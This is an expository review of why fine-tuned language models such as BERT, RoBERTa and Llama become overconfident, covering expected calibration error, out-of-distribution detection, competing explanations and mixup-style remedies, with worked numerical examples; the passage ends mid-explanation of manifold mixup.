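# Overconfidence in fine-tuned language models: calibration, regularisers and out-of-distribution detection

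## Confidence, calibration and out-of-distribution inputs

A text classifier is overconfident when the probabilities it assigns to its answers are higher, on average, than the share of those answers that are right. Language models often become overconfident during fine-tuning, when developers take a model already trained on general text and train it further on labelled examples of one task. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared two classifiers trained to sort messages from 15 online newsgroups by topic. One was a small convolutional network of the kind introduced in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), with a single layer of learned filters on top of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. The other was BERT, a much larger language model from Google. BERT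 was more accurate than the small network (87.4% against 83.9%), but it also had a higher expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy (9.5% against 4.0%).

Kong and colleagues then gave both classifiers messages from five other newsgroups, on topics absent from the training data. None of the available labels was correct for these messages, but BERT still classified them with high confidence. Researchers disagree about which method best makes a fine-tuned model's confidence match its accuracy, and about whether better calibration makes it easier to detect inputs from outside the known classes.

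### From pre-training to a probability

BERT is trained in two stages. The first is pre-training, for which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This needs no human labels, because the answers are in the original text. The smaller of their two models, which Kong and colleagues used, has 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

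BERT turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers, and a new classification layer converts that vector into one score, or logit, per class. For 15 topics, the new layer has 15 × 768 = 11,520 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all 110 million existing parameters. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 7,010 labelled messages.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

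$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities come to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the answer alone and lifts the confidence to 0.98. Confidence therefore depends on the spread of the logits, while accuracy depends only on which one is largest. (Temperature scaling, a common remedy, exploits this by dividing every logit by the same number.)

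During fine-tuning, each example has a one-hot label, which assigns probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. In the example above, if the first class is correct, the loss is 0.17 at a confidence of 0.84, 0.02 at 0.98, and zero only at 1.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected value of this loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones. That guarantee applies to the whole population of possible inputs, but a network of BERT's size can fit a few thousand training examples almost perfectly. Most explanations of overconfidence start with this near-perfect fit.

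### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The practical solution is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages.

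A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence along the horizontal axis and accuracy up the vertical one. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may concern a handful of cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its bin:

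$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins and $n$ predictions; $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 40 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.80. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.65, and 30 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, each bin holds half the predictions, and so

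$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.10.$$

The model is overconfident in both groups here. If 35 of the second group had been right, it would have been underconfident there by 0.05, but the ECE would still be 0.10. ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction, so careful papers also report average confidence minus accuracy.

An ECE of 0.10, or 10%, is ordinary for a fine-tuned classifier. On the six datasets Kong and colleagues used, BERT's ECE, averaged over five training runs, ranged from 6.7% to 11.6%. Much larger models have similar ECEs. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, using LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The model's ECE ranged from 7% to 17%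 on six reasoning benchmarks.

More labelled data may not fix overconfidence either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) varied the training set of a smaller model from 5% of the available rows to all of them. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the rows and by 6.6 points with all of them, even though the training procedure had rescaled the outputs. The ECE ranged from 4.1% to 9.6% with no steady trend, and the differences between training set sizes were about as large as those between repeated runs, so the experiment cannot show that extra data makes calibration worse.

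### What the ECE hides

ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most popular setting is 15 bins of equal width, but *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) uses 10. ECE figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the models and data are.

Binned ECE tends to be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Roelofs and colleagues drew samples of 200 predictions from a simulated model with perfect calibration and computed each sample's ECE with 15 bins. The scores were systematically and substantially positive. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes this to noise in each bin's estimated accuracy. If a bin holds ten predictions at a confidence of 0.9, nine are right on average, but chance will often make it eight or ten, and the absolute value in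 the formula counts either deviation as error. Small test sets and many bins make this bias worse.

This also affects the choice of recalibration method. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used the standard ECE to choose among three recalibration methods, then compared the result with the choice based on a more careful estimate of the true calibration error. The two choices matched for only three of the ten classifiers. With a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and adapts the number of bins to the data, the choice matched that of the careful estimate for seven. These results do not undermine the comparison between BERT and the small network, where the test set held 5,833 messages and the gap was more than five points, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of half a point.

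Errors can also cancel inside a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example with a yes-or-no predictor. Half the cases in a bin get a score of 0.35 and the other half 0.65, and the true rate is 0.5 for all of them. Every score is off by 0.15, but the average is 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins leave less room for cancellation, but each holds fewer examples, so its estimate is noisier. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no method can accurately estimate the ideal, unbinned error for every possible data distribution, however large the sample. It still describes ECE as the most widely used measure.

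The last weakness is in the concept of calibration rather than its estimate. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) imagines ten pictures, seven of them of cats. A model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. On 15 equally common newsgroup topics, a model that ignored the message and gave every topic a probability of 1/15 would also have an ECE of zero, and be right about 7% of the time. Such a model is calibrated but useless, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. ECE therefore means little without accuracy, and Kong and colleagues accordingly define the goal as lower calibration error without a significant loss of accuracy.

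### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The discussion so far assumes that test inputs are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Papers use "out-of-distribution" for two different kinds of input that break this assumption. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes them with examples. A classifier trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews may be given book reviews, where the vocabulary changes but both labels still apply. A flight-booking system may receive a request for meal vouchers, which fits none of its categories. The clearest names are domain shift for the book reviews and out-of-distribution (OOD) input for the voucher request.

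Calibration means the same thing under domain shift, so when accuracy falls, as it usually does, confidence should fall with it. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested it on MNLI, which has the same task but uses text from other genres. Accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 73.5% and ECE rose from 2.5% to 7.0%. Confidence fell, but by less than it should have. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they took a Llama model fine-tuned on the question set OpenBookQA and tested it on college physics. Accuracy dropped from 87.9% to 42.4% and ECE rose from 9.8% to 38.4%. They call this an out-of-distribution test, but it is domain shift, because one of the offered answers to each physics question is still correct.

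For an input outside every class there is no accuracy to match. Kong and colleagues ask that the model spread its probability evenly,

$$P(Y = j) = \frac{1}{K} \quad \text{for each of the } K \text{ classes,}$$

so that a classifier of 15 topics should have a confidence of about 0.07 on a message about a sixteenth. They call this calibration too, but it is a different requirement. Every answer to such an input is wrong, so a confidence that matched accuracy would be zero, and a softmax over $K$ classes cannot go below $1/K$ for its top answer. The even spread is better understood as a convention for "none of these" in a model that has no such option. It follows that a model can be well calibrated on in-distribution inputs and still fail this requirement completely, because nothing in the ECE of an ordinary test set depends on inputs from outside the classes.

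### Detection by confidence

The simplest way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to flag every input on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this as a baseline for later methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The same rule can flag likely mistakes on in-distribution inputs.

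Two figures describe how well a given threshold works. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model assigns confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 to three in-distribution inputs, and 0.95 and 0.80 to two OOD inputs. A threshold of 0.96 flags the three inputs below it, including both OOD ones, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, so F1 is 0.

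AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. In the example, five of the six such pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

The same remedy can affect the two scores very differently. Lowering all five confidences by 0.46 would not change their order or the AUROC, but it would raise F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from 0 to 0.8. Whether that counts as better detection depends on whether the user may choose a new threshold for each model. Kong and colleagues, whose own score (NBAUCC) averages F1 over a fixed range of thresholds, hold that a calibrated model should work at low thresholds.

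Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found that a classifier's average confidence on out-of-distribution inputs can be a poor guide to how well its confidence separates them from in-distribution inputs. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Real digits mostly got even higher confidence, so the AUROC for separating them from noise was 90%. A simple text classifier that they trained on 15 newsgroup topics had a lower average confidence of 65% on five unseen topics, but its AUROC was only 75%.

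A low AUROC under domain shift can be consistent with good calibration. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a classifier trained on film reviews was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on Yelp's business reviews. Its confidence separated the two sources with an AUROC of 57.5%, close to chance. A calibrated model should behave this way, since it was about as accurate on the business reviews and had no reason to be less confident. The same method reached an AUROC of 78.9% on news stories from categories absent from training.

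Some researchers doubt that confidence is the right signal for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that it measures uncertainty about which known label fits, not whether any label fits. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may rightly have low confidence on an ambiguous picture of a cat, but it may have high confidence on a picture of an aeroplane that happens to share the features that distinguish one animal from the other.

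## Why fine-tuning makes models overconfident

Researchers give four main explanations for the overconfidence of fine-tuned models. Training can keep raising a large network's confidence on the training examples after the network classifies all of them correctly. Small datasets leave estimation errors that inflate confidence even in simple models. Fine-tuning may erase what a model learned about uncertainty during pre-training. Training examples that repeat facts a model already knows may also raise its confidence without raising its accuracy. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about which models and datasets will produce the most overconfidence.

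### Excess capacity and one-hot labels

A softmax with finite logits can approach the one-hot target of 1 but never reach it, so cross-entropy loss on a correct answer keeps falling as the logits grow. If the larger and smaller logits of a two-class classifier differ by a margin $m$, its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ on a correct answer and $\ln(1+e^{m})$ on a wrong one. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer has the same margin, all training answers are right, and 90% of test answers are right.

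| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

Doubling the margin from 2 to 4 changes none of the answers. Training loss falls by 86%, but test loss rises because the loss on each wrong answer increases from about 2 to about 4. Test loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy, but nothing in the training set penalises a larger margin. The slope of the training loss is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence, so the pressure to enlarge the margin weakens as confidence rises but never disappears. How overconfident the model becomes depends on how long training continues and whether anything else limits the weights.

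Capacity matters because a small network usually gets some training examples wrong, and the high loss on those mistakes keeps its logits small. A network that can fit every example has no such mistakes to limit its logits. Guo and colleagues saw the effect in a 110-layer image classifier, whose test loss rose late in training while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They also found that ECE grew with network depth and width. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept lowering ECE well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. They say they cannot claim that capacity or weak regularisation causes miscalibration, only that both are closely related to it.

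Kong and colleagues apply this argument to language models. Pre-training on a huge corpus requires a very large model (their example is Google's T5, with about 11 billion parameters), and fine-tuning then trains that model on only a few thousand labelled examples. The argument is plausible, but their comparison of BERT with a small convolutional network is weak evidence for it, because the two differ in architecture and pre-training as well as size. Size alone does not predict calibration error. Desai and Durrett compared BERT with a network that had 4 million parameters and no such pre-training, and found that BERT had the lower ECE on two of three tasks (2.7% against 3.7%, and 2.5% against 7.0%) and the higher ECE on the third (2.5% against 1.3%).

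### What happens as training continues

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested the capacity argument more directly. They varied six factors: dataset difficulty, the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of trainable parameters, model size, and whether the model was pre-trained. They used T5 and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but more extensive pre-training, on tasks that included judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), classifying sentence pairs (MNLI), and sorting questions from Yahoo into ten topics.

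They describe two phases. In the under-fitted phase, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the over-fitted phase, accuracy hardly changes while confidence keeps rising, and ECE rises with it. Real language models thus show the same pattern as the table of margins above.

Their experiments suggest that extra capacity damages calibration mainly once it has stopped improving accuracy. In one set, they trained only adapters, small modules inserted into the network, and varied their width from 1 to 1,024. Accuracy stayed about constant, since even narrow adapters could learn the tasks, but confidence and ECE increased with width. In another set, they trained only between 1 and 50 "soft tokens", extra vectors added to the input. This is a much weaker way to adapt a model, and here extra parameters raised accuracy and confidence at nearly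 the same rate, so ECE fell. Larger versions of T5 had lower ECE on SST-2 and MNLI, where they were also substantially more accurate, but on the Yahoo topics, accuracy reached a plateau and ECE grew with model size.

Average confidence in wrong answers rose throughout training, in both phases. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, it reached 87.4%, compared with 97.6% for right answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn to become calibrated. High confidence in wrong answers is not enough to establish this. Pavlovic's model that always answers "cat" has an ECE of zero, although it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. When confidence in wrong answers is high, confidence is of little use for finding mistakes unless confidence in right answers is much higher. The growing gap between confidence and accuracy in the over-fitted phase is better evidence of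 miscalibration.

### Too little data for the number of features

Overconfidence can also arise in a small model with plenty of data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved this for logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a logit, and converts the logit to a probability with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

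- Each input $x$ has $d$ independent features, each with a standard normal distribution.
- The true labels follow a logistic model, $P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w_\star^\top x)$, so the fitted model has the right form.
- Training minimises cross-entropy loss on $n$ examples, without regularisation.
- Both $n$ and $d$ go to infinity, while the length of $w_\star$ stays fixed and $d/n$ approaches a constant $\kappa$. This constant is positive but no larger than some $\kappa_0$, which depends only on the length of $w_\star$.

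Let $\hat f(x)$ be the fitted model's probability for class 1. Then for every $p$ between 0.5 and 1, almost surely,

$$p - P\bigl(Y=1 \mid \hat f(X)=p\bigr) \;\to\; C_{p,\kappa} > 0, \qquad C_{p,\kappa} = C_p\,\kappa + o(\kappa).$$

The fitted model is thus overconfident at every level of confidence, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$ when that ratio is small. More data shrinks the error, but the model remains overconfident. This result requires $d$ to grow along with $n$. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, classical statistics predicts that the error at a given level is about as likely to be negative as positive.

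The proof shows where the error comes from. With normally distributed inputs, the calibration error of a fitted weight vector $\hat w$ is exactly

$$p - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\hat\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\hat\theta \cdot Z\right)\right],$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the angle between the fitted and true weights and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights have length 1.1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95. When the model's logit is 2, the true logit averages only $2 \times 0.95 / 1.1 = 1.73$, with some spread around that average. The model's confidence is 0.88, but the true probability is about 0.84. Here the fitted weights are slightly too long and point in slightly the wrong direction, and both errors make the model's logit too large.

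Bai and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. A five-class version they trained on 25,000 real photographs, with 3,072 features each, was also overconfident, even though the inputs are not normally distributed and the true labels need not follow a logistic model.

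The result does not extend to every classifier. Bai and colleagues obtained an underconfident model by replacing the logistic function with a specially built curve and using a matching loss, though it was underconfident only at confidences between about 0.50 and 0.51. Regularisation also weakens the effect, since it usually shrinks the fitted weights. The theorem does not directly cover a network such as BERT, whose features change during fine-tuning. Its main contribution to the debate is showing that overconfidence does not prove a model had enough capacity to memorise its training data.

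### Forgetting what pre-training taught

Unlike the classifiers above, fine-tuned language models were first trained on another task, and their probabilities on that task may have been reasonable. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) measured RoBERTa's calibration before fine-tuning by having it fill in masked words in Wikipedia text and the texts of six labelled datasets. With 15% of the words masked, as in pre-training, ECE ranged from 2.7% to 7.5%. With 50% masked, it ranged from 4.3% to 10.1%, a modest increase for a much harder task. The paper takes this as evidence that the pre-trained model handles uncertainty well across many kinds of text.

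They then fine-tuned RoBERTa to decide whether two Quora questions have the same meaning. During training they tracked its average confidence on three kinds of input: other Quora pairs, pairs of sentences from Twitter, and unrelated Wikipedia text. Confidence rose on all three. It was highest on the Wikipedia text throughout, where it neared 100% after three epochs, or passes through the training data. He and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. As support, they plotted the model's internal representations of texts from the different sources. The sources were much harder to tell apart after fine-tuning, so the classifier had less information for treating unfamiliar text differently.

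Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour on inputs with even less content. RoBERTa fine-tuned on film-review sentiment averaged 96.3% confidence on strings of random words, only two points below its confidence on real reviews. When fine-tuned on the ten Yahoo topics, it averaged 78.5% confidence on random words, far above the 10% it would have if it spread its confidence evenly across the topics.

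Forgetting explains this behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than it explains ordinary overconfidence on in-distribution ones. In He and colleagues' runs, the fine-tuned model had an ECE of 2.4% on Quora pairs, while RoBERTa had an ECE of 4.2% when filling in masked words in the same dataset. Choosing between two labels is not strictly comparable to choosing among a whole vocabulary, but these figures show no loss of calibration on familiar text. Chen and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks also supports this distinction. A network that starts from random weights has nothing to forget, yet pre-training improved ECE only negligibly on MNLI and the Yahoo topics.

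The Quora experiment alone cannot separate forgetting from the growth of logits, even for unfamiliar inputs, because both increase as training continues. One of the two labels also means "different meaning", which might seem a reasonable answer for text that is not a pair of matching questions. He and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the role of forgetting, since most of the methods they tried for keeping a model close to its pre-trained state also lowered its ECE under domain shift.

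### Training on familiar facts

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that a model becomes overconfident when its fine-tuning data repeats what it learned in pre-training. They sorted training questions from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, into known and unknown according to whether Llama3-8B answered them correctly over repeated attempts. They then built six training sets of equal size, with ratios of unknown to known questions ranging from 5:0 to 0:5.

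Calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew, on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to raise ECE. Accuracy followed no regular pattern across the six mixtures, so lower accuracy does not obviously explain the trend. The amount of data cannot explain it either, because the training sets were equal in size.

The course of training suggests how this overconfidence develops. In the model trained only on known questions, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas the two rose together in the model trained only on unknown questions. By step 600, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better in the model trained on unknown questions, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77. Wang and colleagues call this "OOD detection", but all the test questions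 have a valid answer, so the result provides no evidence about inputs outside the known classes.

These results closely fit the account of growing logits. A model that can already answer most of its training questions soon has few mistakes left to correct, and most of the remaining training steps only increase its confidence. It is less clear that prior knowledge itself is the cause, because known questions are by construction the ones the model finds easy, and easy examples might have the same effect in a model with no pre-training. Removing known examples also doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted 25% of them from ordinary training sets, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but got worse on OpenBookQA. Their remedy, CogCalib, therefore keeps the known examples and restrains the model's confidence on them.

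### Two conflicting measurements from 2020

These explanations help account for conflicting findings in the early literature. In 2020, Kong and colleagues described severe miscalibration in BERT, while Desai and Durrett called BERT and RoBERTa calibrated on in-distribution inputs. A later study by He and colleagues reproduced Desai and Durrett's low ECEs on the same tasks. The studies used similar models but very different training conditions.

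| Study | Training examples | Classes | Epochs | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 7,010–22,552 | 8–134 | up to 5 or 10 | 6.7–11.6% |
| Desai and Durrett | 73,547–549,368 | 2–4 | up to 3, with early stopping | 1.8–2.7% |
| He and colleagues | 73,547–549,368 | 2–4 | 3 | 1.4–2.4% |

Of the three differences, the number of classes is the least convincing explanation. In Kong and colleagues' results, BERT's ECE was lower on scientific articles with 134 classes (6.7%) than on Yahoo questions with 10 classes (10.5%).

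The amount of data is a more likely explanation. BERT's final layer receives 768 features. If fine-tuning trained only that layer, the ratio of features to examples would be about 0.11 for Kong and colleagues' smallest dataset and 0.0014 for Desai and Durrett's largest. Bai and colleagues' theorem suggests why a difference of this size could matter, although it does not cover this case. Wang and colleagues provide a comparison within one task, WinoGrande, in which the model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Llama3-8B had an ECE of 20.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on 580 examples and 14.8% after fine-tuning on 2,258.

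More data reduced the calibration error on WinoGrande by making the model's answers better, not by making it less confident. Its error rate fell from 22.0% to 15.5%, and in both cases the ECE was almost as large as the error rate, which happens when a model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. Extra data may not help in this way where accuracy has little room to improve, which could be why *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* found no steady trend in ECE as the training set grew twentyfold.

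Chen and colleagues' results show that differences in the number of training examples and classes cannot alone explain the conflicting findings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with 373,067 examples and three classes, conditions much like Desai and Durrett's. The model's average confidence was 96.2% and its accuracy 85.9%, a gap of about ten points. T5 had a gap of eight points on the same data. They framed the task as filling in a masked word, which may account for some of the difference from Desai and Durrett's results.

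Training length is another likely factor. Chen and colleagues' training curves for MNLI run to 225,000 steps. Desai and Durrett trained RoBERTa for at most three epochs, or about 52,000 steps on their largest dataset, and could stop earlier if held-out performance stopped improving. This comparison is rough because a step processes one batch of examples, and batch sizes may differ between the studies. Kong and colleagues used much smaller datasets than Desai and Durrett but allowed more passes over them, which gave BERT more opportunity to fit each example and then keep raising its confidence.

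The most plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that Desai and Durrett's models stopped training before confidence had moved far ahead of accuracy, while Kong and colleagues' models trained well into the over-fitted phase. This is an inference from the published settings. Neither study used the other's datasets or training schedule, and the learning rates and tasks also differed. If the inference is right, whether fine-tuned BERT is well calibrated depends as much on the training recipe as on the model.

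### Larger models and combined causes

Today's chat models usually go through instruction tuning, in which developers train a pre-trained model on requests paired with suitable responses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues find that instruction tuning harms calibration, and that the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model, adds to the harm. None of the four explanations, in its simple form, accounts for an effect of formatting. This effect suggests that a model's confidence depends partly on the setting in which a question appears, as well as on what the model has learned about the answer.

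Michael and colleagues find that models are overconfident on hard tests but underconfident on easy ones. This would happen if confidence varied less from test to test than accuracy does. Chen and colleagues' RoBERTa model shows the overconfidence on hard tests. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it was 85.9% accurate on MNLI and 29.8% accurate on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool such models, but its average confidence fell only from 96.2% to 90.9%. Underconfidence on easy tests is harder to explain if training simply pushes all confidence too high. It also means that errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over many tests.

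Most of the explanations are compatible. Excess capacity and limited data both mean that the model has many parameters relative to its number of training examples. When a logistic regression has more features than examples and can separate the classes perfectly, its weights grow without limit, as in the table of margins. With many more examples than features, the weights settle at a finite length that is still slightly too large. Familiar training data fits the same explanation because accuracy stops improving earlier in training, and after that only confidence continues to rise.

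Forgetting is a separate reason for high confidence, specifically on text unlike anything in the fine-tuning set. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, even though they treat the model's prior knowledge as a source of overconfidence and He and colleagues want to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. He and colleagues are referring to the general features that let a model distinguish one kind of text from another, while Wang and colleagues are referring to the overlap between particular training questions and facts the model can already recall. A model could lose those general features while becoming overconfident about facts it already knew.

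Researchers disagree mainly about which cause matters most, and the answer probably depends on the type of input. For in-distribution inputs, the evidence points to continued training after accuracy has levelled off, which small datasets make worse. Limiting the growth of logits or correcting their scale afterwards should reduce this overconfidence. For inputs outside the known classes, correcting the scale may not be enough, because a model that no longer represents unfamiliar text differently from familiar text has little basis for giving it lower confidence.

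## Training on interpolated examples

With one-hot labels, a model can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by widening the gap between its logits, but graded labels limit how far this works. Suppose a two-class model sees an input whose label puts 0.7 on the first class and 0.3 on the second. The loss is lowest when the model predicts those same probabilities, which requires the first logit to exceed the second by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the loss rises if the gap grows beyond that.

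Most datasets lack graded labels, but developers can create them. Ordinary training scores the model only at the training examples, which are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and does not constrain its answers in between. A large network can therefore switch from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in another over a very short distance. If it switches in the wrong place, it gives confident wrong answers to nearby test inputs. Interpolation methods create artificial examples between the real ones and train the model to change its answer gradually.

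### Mixup

The best-known interpolation method, mixup, dates from 2017, when its inventors used it to make image classifiers more accurate. It combines two random training examples, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, into a new one:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha).$$

The mixing ratio $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how evenly the two examples tend to be mixed. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, nearly every mixture consists almost entirely of one example. When $\alpha$ is 1, all ratios are equally likely, and when it is very large, nearly every mixture is close to half and half. On average, the example with the smaller share makes up 16% of the mixture at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 25% at $\alpha = 1$.

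For example, two inputs with two features each might be (0.2, 1.0), from the first of three classes, and (0.8, −0.4), from the third. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the mixed input is (0.38, 0.58) and its label is (0.7, 0, 0.3). A model that gives this input probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.40. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, at probabilities of 0.7, 0 and 0.3, so the model's high confidence in the first class increases its loss.

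Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study what the method does to calibration. Most of their experiments used image classifiers. These are their results for an 18-layer network on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
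|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |

(The middle row uses 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.) Light mixing improved calibration a little. Heavier mixing made calibration much worse because the model became underconfident, but accuracy stayed about the same. Tuning $\alpha$ for accuracy alone would therefore have given little reason to choose the well-calibrated version.

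More impressively, ECE showed no upward trend when Thulasidasan and colleagues trained some of their image models with mixup for 1,000 epochs. Training loss stayed well above zero, whereas without mixup it fell almost to zero. The model hardly ever sees the same mixture twice, so it cannot memorise the training set in the usual way, and with graded labels, increasing the logits without limit does not keep reducing the loss. If overconfidence comes mainly from continuing to train after accuracy has levelled off, this is how a remedy should behave.

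Mixup changes both the inputs and the labels, so either might explain the calibration benefit. The same researchers tested this by mixing images but giving each mixture the one-hot label of its larger ingredient. The benefit disappeared. They conclude that hard labels contribute to overconfidence and that extra variety in the inputs doesn't correct it. The test is slightly biased against input mixing, since labelling a 55:45 blend of a cat and a dog as certainly a cat itself teaches overconfidence. Soft labels alone were not sufficient either. Label smoothing, which softens every label by a fixed amount and leaves the inputs unchanged, raised the ECE of the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 2.3% to 8.9%.

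### Mixing text

Photographs can be averaged pixel by pixel, but this doesn't work for text, because a language model receives each word piece as its entry number in a vocabulary, and the entry halfway between two others is some unrelated word. Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore mixed the embeddings, the vectors into which the network converts words before any other processing. They tested this on film reviews and on questions sorted by type, using the small convolutional network that Kim introduced in 2014, and calibration improved on all three of their text datasets. They deliberately left out the newest language models.

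Embedding mixtures have their own oddity. The vector at each position is a blend of two words that happen to stand at the same place in their texts, and it usually corresponds to no word at all. A pre-trained model has never processed such a sequence. Manifold mixup avoids this by letting the network process both texts separately up to some hidden layer $l$ and mixing the results:

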